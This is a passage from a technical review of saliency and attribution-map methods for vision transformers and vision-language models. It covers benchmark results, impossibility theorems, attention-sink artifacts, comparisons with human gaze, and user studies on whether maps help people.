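This approach would suit gaze-prediction models. One could add a badge to a photo of a plain jacket, confirm that the predicted focal point moves to the badge, and check whether an attribution map for the new focal point highlights it. Removing the badge restores the original photo exactly.

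### The pointing game

The pointing game needs no special images. It counts a hit when the highest point of the map for a label lies on the labelled object. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) still uses it, alongside the insertion and deletion tests.

Like Twitter's cropper, the pointing game uses only the location of a map's maximum. A map that puts 2% of its total on a dog's nose and the other 98% on the sofa gets a hit as long as its highest point is on the nose.

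A hit is also often easy to get. *Does Explainability Transfer?* uses the smallest rectangle around the object as the target. These rectangles cover 59% of the image on average, and random points hit them 61% of the time. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 92%. Grad-CAM reached 100% on three of the transformer-based networks.

The paper then measured how much of each map falls within the object's exact outline, where a random map would get 18%. On the three networks where Grad-CAM had scored perfectly, it now scored 51%, 55% and 60%. No method exceeded 60% on any network, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of gradients from noisy copies of the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM did poorly on both measures on a transformer with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation.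 It hit the rectangle only 55% of the time, less often than random points, and had 27% of its map on the object.

Using the exact outline fixes the scoring, but the pointing game still measures whether a map agrees with the label, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. For the classifier that recognises boats by water, the test scores an unfaithful map that peaks on the boat above a faithful map that peaks on the water. A gaze map would probably also score well because people tend to look at objects, even though it comes from another model and contains no information about the classifier. The pointing game is a reasonable test for software that is supposed to find objects.

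### Small changes to the image

Adebayo et al. mention papers by Kindermans et al. and Ghorbani et al. that show how to manipulate attribution maps. In their example, Kindermans et al. add the same constant to every pixel and adjust the network to compensate.

If a network computes 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and the two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.6, the output is 1.2, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each pixel 0.6. Suppose a second network receives the same images with 0.4 added to both pixels, and subtracts 1.6 at the end to compensate. It gives the same output as the first network for every image, and has the same gradient. But with the same baseline, integrated gradients now give the pixels 1.8 and 1.0, so the first pixel looks more important.

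One can reply that black is now 0.4 instead of 0, so the baseline should move too, which restores the original values. This defence is fair, but it depends on the user knowing which baseline is appropriate.

Edits that people can hardly see can also change a map without changing the prediction. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.001 sin(1000*x*) shows how. Its value stays within 0.001 of *x*, but a tiny change in *x* can move its gradient anywhere between 0 and 2. SmoothGrad averages over such changes, and in *Does Explainability Transfer?* its maps were more stable than plain gradient maps on all eight networks.

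A gradient map should sometimes change a lot even when the prediction barely changes. If Ana's peak saliency is 5.00 and Ben's is 4.99, raising Ben's by 0.02 increases the predicted maximum saliency by only 0.01, but the map moves from her face to his. This is correct because the maximum now depends on Ben, so a map that stayed on Ana would be less faithful, even though it would be more stable.

A method can also be stable because its maps show very little. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, attention rollout was the most stable method in the benchmark, but its maps were nearly flat. Their highest point fell inside the object's rectangle 64% of the time, barely more often than a random point would.

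Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights locations by higher derivatives, can be unstable on the same network. Its formula divides by a sum that can come close to zero when every patch exchanges information with every other. In a test on 100 images, its median instability score was 2, but the highest was 523. The benchmark's average for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 was 0.19.

### What no map of a certain kind can guarantee

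In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether we can use an attribution value to predict how the output would respond if we changed the input, such as whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Their theorem covers methods that have both completeness, the adding-up property of integrated gradients, and linearity. A method has linearity if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the value it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

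Completeness can force two models to have the same attribution even when they respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Suppose an image has one pixel with brightness 0.5, the baseline is black, and both models output 0 for the baseline and 0.4 for the image. Completeness requires the pixel's attribution to equal the change in output, which is 0.4 for both models. But one model's output may rise steadily with brightness, while the other's reaches 0.6 at a brightness of 0.3 and is falling at 0.5. Brightening the pixel slightly would then raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

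The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under two conditions. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes that we are asking about, as a black image usually does. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. Then, for any rule that decides between two hypotheses from the attribution value,

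specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

These are the rates at which the rule is guaranteed to be right under each hypothesis. No rule can guarantee better results than a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on both.

A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including ones that training would never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image datasets and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range to measure how the output responded. They then tried to predict from the attribution values whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and whether the pixel had much effect. Predictions from integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing, and so were those from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. On some datasets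 of ordinary measurements, such as the chemical properties of wines, the last three methods did much better.

The image experiments used single pixels, which have tiny effects, and people rarely use an attribution map to learn about one pixel. The methods might do better on larger regions. But the theorem also extends to groups of inputs, so any improvement would have to come from something about the trained networks rather than from the methods' mathematical properties.

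All the methods identify a linear model correctly. For small enough changes to the input, the gradient always correctly shows whether the output responds. The theorem rules out this guarantee for complete and linear methods. It does not apply to Grad-CAM and RISE, which are not complete, but nobody has proved when they are reliable.

The surest approach is to make the change and run the model again. Suppose we want to know whether changing an input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01, and we know that the output never changes faster than the input. According to a formula in the paper, *n* random changes detect the effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6*ⁿ*, so five runs give at least a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when inputs can act together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs. But people mostly have a few specific questions about a cropper, such as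 whether a darker background would have moved the focal point, and each takes only a few edited copies of the photo to answer.

Neighbouring pixels often carry almost the same information, so a network may rely on different ones after retraining, even if it is equally accurate. A ranking that is faithful to both versions has to differ between them, and one that stays the same is unfaithful to at least one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable across retraining and complete in such cases. "Complete" here presumably means that the ranking always puts one input above the other, not that values add up to a total. Declaring a tie would avoid the contradiction. The paper works through cases for simpler models such as random forests, but its four-line core argument applies to any type of model.

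### The methods on current transformers

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, from August 2026, tests old and new methods under the same conditions. In the table, "agreement" is the benchmark's faithfulness estimate, which measures how well attribution values match the changes in output as pixels are removed 448 at a time. "Instability" measures how much the maps change when the image changes slightly. Higher agreement and lower instability are better.

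| Method | Agreement, ResNet-50 | Agreement, ViT-B/16 | Instability, ViT-B/16 | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.14 | −0.05 | 2.69 | 0.03 s |
| SmoothGrad | 0.11 | −0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.11 | 0.48 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1.94 | 0.03 s |
| Attention rollout | – | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 s |
| AttnLRP | – | −0.03 | 0.93 | 0.06 s |
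| Covering patches | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 11.01 s |
| RISE | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.67 s |

Grad-CAM has the best agreement on the convolutional network and almost none on the transformer. On the transformer, RISE and covering patches, the two methods that run the model on altered images, agree best. Their lead is small, and over all eight networks the differences in agreement narrowly miss statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. RISE is also stable partly because its maps are diffuse, with high values even in irrelevant areas. The times are only a rough guide, since SmoothGrad averages many gradients and cannot really be faster than computing one.

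The benchmark takes the absolute value of every map before scoring it. This puts integrated gradients and AttnLRP at a disadvantage, because their negative values mark pixels that lower the output. It may explain why AttnLRP does so poorly here when it clearly beat attention rollout in *Tracing the Evidence*. Of the methods listed here, attention rollout comes last in this benchmark, in *Tracing the Evidence* and in *What Helps—and What Hurts*.

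Two of the newer methods, attention rollout and AttnLRP, could run as designed on only one of the benchmark's seven transformer-based networks, ViT-B/16. The other six calculate attention in ways that these methods have no rules for.

A method's good result on one network is also weak evidence that it will do well on another. When the benchmark's researchers ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each network, the rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, and it was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and one of the transformers with linear attention. They still recommend Grad-CAM as the default for transformers without linear attention because it needs little compute and is generally reliable. They base this mainly on how well Grad-CAM finds objects, and its agreement score of 0.01 on ViT-B/16 gives little reason to think that its maps show what that network uses.

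## Attention weights, human gaze and what people conclude from a map

A transformer already calculates attention weights, so drawing them over a photo takes little extra work. Attention rollout did badly in the tests above, but *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people still widely read attention maps as a record of where a vision-language model looks. Others trust a map because it matches where humans look, or because it seems to make the model easier to understand.

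### How attention weights become a map

Researchers call a vision transformer's description of a patch a token. The network also has a class token, which belongs to no patch. The classifier's answer comes from the class token after the last layer. In each layer, the network computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* from every token. The weight of token *j* in the update of token *i* depends on how well *i*'s query matches *j*'s key:

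αᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key. The layer then adds Σ αᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ to token *i*. Every layer has several heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different learned weights. An attention map usually shows the class token's attention weights on the patches in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

By the last layer, the token at a dog's position may contain a lot of information from the sky, because earlier layers have mixed the patches. Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), is meant to trace this mixing back to the image. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the steps for a vision transformer. Rollout first averages the heads' weights in each layer to get one matrix *A*, then replaces *A* with ½*A* + ½*I*, where *I* is the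 identity matrix. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together and takes the class token's row as the map.

Suppose a network has two layers and a photo has two patches, a dog and some sky. In the first layer, the dog's token has a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the sky, while every other token has all its weight on itself. In the second layer, the class token has all its weight on the dog's token. A map of the last layer shows only the dog. Under rollout, the dog's token is 60% dog and 40% sky after the first layer. Half of that mixture goes to the class token in the second layer, so the dog gets 0.3 and the sky gets 0.2.

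Rollout assumes that tokens mix linearly in proportion to their attention weights (*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, 2023), so it ignores the value vectors. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of size 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the class token. A patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of size 1 adds 0.1, about eleven times as much, but rollout gives it a ninth as much credit. The map is also the same for every label, so it cannot show why the classifier answered "dog" rather than "sofa". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, and does not claim that it tracks how the tokens change.

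### Bright patches with nothing in them

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that the peaks in attention maps often lie on plain background. They had noticed that a program that finds objects using a network's internal features worked unexpectedly badly with DINOv2. About 2.4% of DINOv2's output patch tokens had a norm, or overall size, above 150, while most were below 100. These outliers tended to occur on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, as in a uniform background.

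The researchers then tested what information the outliers contained. Given one token, a simple classifier identified the token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for normal tokens and 22.8% for outliers. A classifier that used one token to identify the type of aircraft in a photo was right 17.1% of the time with a normal token and 79.1% with an outlier. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large networks learn to discard the content of redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

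The class token can therefore get useful information from a token in an empty part of the sky. The attention map correctly shows which token the information came from, but that token mostly no longer describes the patch of sky at its position, although readers of the map naturally assume it does.

Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and can serve as storage. On one dataset, the object-finding program's success rate with DINOv2 rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, so a cleaner map doesn't always make the features more useful.

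Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in one OpenCLIP network to fewer than ten neurons with consistently high activations. By editing these activations, they could move the outliers, and the attention peak with them, to any patches they chose, and in one picture they arranged the outliers in the shape of a heart. When they moved the outliers to a blank token outside the image, the network's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. When they set the activations to zero instead, accuracy dropped by about 20%, so the network needs the outliers somewhere.

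If someone writes the name of a different object on a photo, another network, CLIP, often gives that name as its answer. The same edit, moving the outliers onto the writing, reduced this trick's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as covering the writing with a uniform colour. If the attention peak moved too, as it did in OpenCLIP, the map would be brightest on a word that now has little effect on CLIP's answer.

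*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a reproduction study, confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model. It also found outliers in several networks with fewer than 300 million parameters, so model size alone does not determine whether outliers appear. A patch can also be bright in an attention map without having an unusually large token, as happens in DINOv2-L. In PVT-b2, a transformer that reduces the image's resolution in stages, the outliers encode position perfectly and are worse than normal tokens for classification. Storage of information about the whole image therefore explains the outliers well in some networks and poorly in others.

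Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much registers and outlier tokens matter in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They broke the tokens down into simpler features and removed the five most active. This reduced the similarity to the original representation by 48% for registers and 0.3% for outliers. But they counted the largest 2.37% of tokens in DINOv2-small as outliers, and according to Baxevanakis and colleagues that model has no such artifacts. The experiment may therefore have compared registers with ordinary patches. Removing the five least active register features reduced similarity by nearly as much, 47%, which suggests that the drop has little to do with what the features represent.

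A cropper that centred photos on the peak of an attention map, as Twitter's did with its gaze map, could therefore show a patch of blank wall. The problem persists in widely used networks. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) again found artifacts in the attention maps of CLIP, DINOv2 and DeiT III (a classifier trained with labels). It found clearer maps in DINOv2 with registers.

### Attention in vision-language models

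Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head still assigns its full weight when no token holds useful information. In language models, much of that weight goes to a few tokens, called attention sinks, regardless of what they contain. Vision-language models also have sinks among their image tokens, and *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that these contribute much less to the model's calculations than other image tokens do.

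Zhang and colleagues looked for sinks in ten vision-language models, using questions about small details in photos. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four sinks per photo received 66% of all the attention on the image. The token with the most attention was never on the object the question was about.

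The keys of these sinks point in almost the same direction as the key of the model's main text sink. Zhang and colleagues removed most of each token's component in that direction and left the rest of the token unchanged. The attention then went back to the text sink, and the highest remaining point in the image was on the right object in 47% of photos. The model gave the same answer as before 99% of the time, so the original peaks had almost no effect on its answers, unlike the outliers that OpenCLIP needed.

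The edit worked even better on InternVL3.5-8B, where it put the peak on the object in 72% of photos, but Pixtral-12B reached only 16%. It did not help with the Gemma-4 models. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, and the text sink is too far from the question, so image tokens act as sinks instead. These tokens also pass on a normal amount of information. With Gemma-4-12B, the edit changed 15% of the answers and still left the peak off the object. The importance of the same kind of bright spot can therefore differ between models.

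Researchers disagree on where the sinks come from. Sinks take 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. The two models share a vision encoder, which suggests that the sinks come from the language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) also finds that the language model makes little use of the encoder's outliers. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, however, Jiang and colleagues saw those outliers in the language model's attention map, and adding a register to the encoder removed them. Both findings could be right, since the studies used different models and Jiang and colleagues averaged the map over all layers.

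The choice of layer also affects what an attention map shows. *SAGE* (2026) reports that in the early and final layers of a vision-language model, attention falls on nearly the same parts of the image whatever the prompt, and that it varies with the prompt mainly in the middle layers. Someone who looks only at the last layer may conclude that the model did not use the prompt.

Cleaned attention maps can be used to crop photos, much as Twitter used saliency predictions. When a model becomes uncertain while reasoning, Zhang and colleagues crop the photo to the window with the highest total attention and show the model this close-up. Accuracy improved by 4.3 points on average over ten models and four benchmarks. This is good evidence that the maps can find useful regions, but it doesn't show that the model relied on those regions in its first attempt, because the benefit comes from a second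 look at higher magnification.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

*Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) compared attention peaks with the gaze of people watching video clips. The study used six transformers with 4, 8 or 12 layers, some trained on labelled images and others on unlabelled images with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. For each head, the researchers measured how close the patch with the highest attention weight from the class token was to where people had looked. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found attention resembled human gaze after DINO training but not after training with labels.

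The University of Osaka announced the result under the headline *Self-trained vision transformers mimic human gaze with surprising precision*, which refers to whole transformers, but the paper's title refers to distinct clusters of attention heads. If only some heads resemble human gaze, a map averaged over all heads may look quite different.

Christian and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 49 people who viewed 200 photos. One group described each scene, and the other described what a person in the photo was paying attention to. They also trained four captioning models on the same two tasks. Each model combined an image encoder, either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, with a text generator, either a transformer or an LSTM, an older type of network that carries memory from word to word. For the transformer generators, which have 32 attention heads, they used the head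 that best matched the human fixations.

The table gives the correlation between model and human maps as a percentage of the average correlation between two people. The last column shows how similar the maps for the two tasks were.

| Encoder and text generator | Person's attention | Scene description | Similarity between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, LSTM | 88.8% | 89.0% | 0.75 |
| Transformer, LSTM | 81.3% | 82.5% | 0.77 |
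| Convolutional, transformer | 73.8% | 60.3% | 0.34 |
| Transformer, transformer | 56.6% | 46.8% | 0.35 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 0.66 |

The score of 89% is the ratio of two low correlations on the first task, 0.24 for the best model and 0.27 between two people. The paper calls the human figure an upper bound, though a model could exceed it. If every person's map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, a model that predicted the shared pattern perfectly would have a correlation of √0.27, or about 0.52, with each person's map, which is more than twice the best model's 0.24.

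The models with the highest scores had diffuse maps that changed little between tasks. A diffuse map can score well on this measure by covering most of the places where anyone might look. The transformer generators' maps were more concentrated and depended more on the task, but they matched human gaze less well.

### Why a human-like map can be unfaithful

Agreement with human gaze makes a map plausible, but eye-tracking data don't show what the model would do if the image changed. For the classifier that recognises boats by the water, an unfaithful map highlighting the boat would match people's gaze better than a faithful one highlighting the water.

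A more direct test is to remove the parts of a model that behave most like people and measure how much worse it performs. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did this with language models that had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA. Some heads attend mostly to the symbol that occurs only once, and their attention varies from pattern to pattern in the same way as the gaze of people doing the task. Removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B, about 16% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads typically reduced it to below 50%. Across 17 models, removing the human-like heads did less damage on average than removing random ones.

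These models processed only text, so the result may not apply to vision transformers. But it shows that attention can closely follow human gaze in heads that contribute little to the answer.

Matching human gaze may not be desirable. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) used maps to choose which parts of a photo a classifier would receive. DINO's attention was a better guide overall than UNISAL, a gaze-prediction model, although it used more of the image. UNISAL's maps tend to have one smooth peak, whereas DINO's heads can highlight several informative regions.

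Fel and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared networks with maps of the features that people consider important for recognising an object. More accurate networks agreed less with people, both on the ClickMe and Clicktionary datasets, which cover nearly 200,000 images, and in a new experiment with human participants. Agreement with people therefore doesn't measure how well a network works. More accurate networks may use image details that people don't need or don't notice.

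### Training a model on human maps

Fel and colleagues responded by training networks to match the human maps, and report that these networks agreed with people more than any others they tested. A common way to do this is to add a penalty to the training objective:

*L* = *L*class + λ *D*(*m*model, *m*human)

The CYBORG loss, from research on detecting synthetic faces, combines *L*class, the usual penalty for wrong labels, with *D*, the difference between the model's map and a human map. The weight λ sets how much *D* counts. The model's map is a class activation map, closely related to Grad-CAM, and the human map shows the regions that people marked.

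Such training can reduce the penalty by making the classifier rely on the regions that people marked, which is useful if it was relying on something irrelevant, such as a watermark. But it can also change the map while leaving the classifier's behaviour unchanged. The edit by Zhang and colleagues shows that this is possible, since it often moved an attention peak onto the right object while 99% of the answers stayed the same. Once a model has been trained on human maps, its agreement with people is no longer independent evidence about the model, because the training optimised for that agreement.

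Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, adjusted only the attention weights of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to match the human maps in SALICON, which come from mouse movements. The transformer's rollout maps moved closer to the human maps on all five measures, and more so than after training on human maps from different images. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same.

But the changes in what the maps highlighted were small. On the paper's density scale, people put 0.077 more attention on living things than on objects, while the transformer's preference for living things rose from 0.021 to 0.029. The same procedure failed on ResNet-50, where the correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

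Knights argues that the transformer has become easier to interpret because psychologists' concepts now describe its attention maps better. Unchanged accuracy is weak support for this, since we would expect it whether the transformer used new regions equally well or only the maps had changed. A deletion test on both versions would help distinguish these possibilities. If the new maps are faithful, covering the regions that became brighter should lower the score more than it did before training.

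### Do maps help the people who use them?

An imperfect map could still help someone predict a model's answers or catch its mistakes. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested several attribution methods on 1,150 participants in three scenarios based on real uses. How much each method helped people understand the AI system varied widely between scenarios. The researchers conclude that improving scores on existing tests is not enough, and call for explanations that give people a different kind of information.

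*HIVE* (2021) examined whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers. Nearly 1,000 participants saw explanations from Grad-CAM or from one of three networks designed to be interpretable. The explanations made people trust the predictions, including incorrect ones, and were not distinct enough for them to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is easy to understand for Grad-CAM, because its map shows a location and the mistake is about what is there. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf, the map for "wolf" will probably be bright on the animal, and so would a map for "husky".

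*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking participants to give detailed ratings of vague concepts, which people do unreliably. It also objects that, for some networks that compare an image with parts of training images, HIVE showed the explanations in a different form from the one the networks use. This second criticism doesn't affect the result for Grad-CAM.

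*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) reports an experiment in which more than 1,560 participants judged whether faces were real or synthetic, first without help and then with the AI's decision, its saliency map or both. People did better when they saw the decision than when they saw the map. This makes sense because a map can highlight someone's ear without showing whether the AI treated it as evidence that the face was real or synthetic.

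Models trained with human guidance supported people better than models trained only on labels. The benefit could come from better decisions or from maps that are easier to follow. The difference matters because, given HIVE's result, a map that is merely easier to follow could also make people more confident in wrong answers. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy trusted it more and were more accurate themselves, so it may be useful to show that accuracy with any map.

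In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users find a spurious cue, a feature that happens to go with the right label in the training data, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They planted such cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. Attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know what cue to look for, especially if the cue had no visible shape, as with a blurred background. The maps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model did not use.

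Such false alarms matter most when few models are flawed. Suppose 10 out of 100 models rely on a spurious cue, and maps lead an auditor to suspect 80% of these but also 30% of the sound ones. The auditor would then suspect 8 flawed models and 27 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of the suspicions would be wrong.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation does this. A good score would show that the explanations contain information about the cue, but a person would still have to notice it.

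Maps can also help when the answer to a question has a definite location in the image. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a vision-language model had to find the man closest to the camera. After they added a register, the attention map clearly showed that the model had located the wrong man. A viewer could recognise this mistake from the map because it was an error of location, unlike that of the classifier that locates a husky correctly but labels it a wolf.
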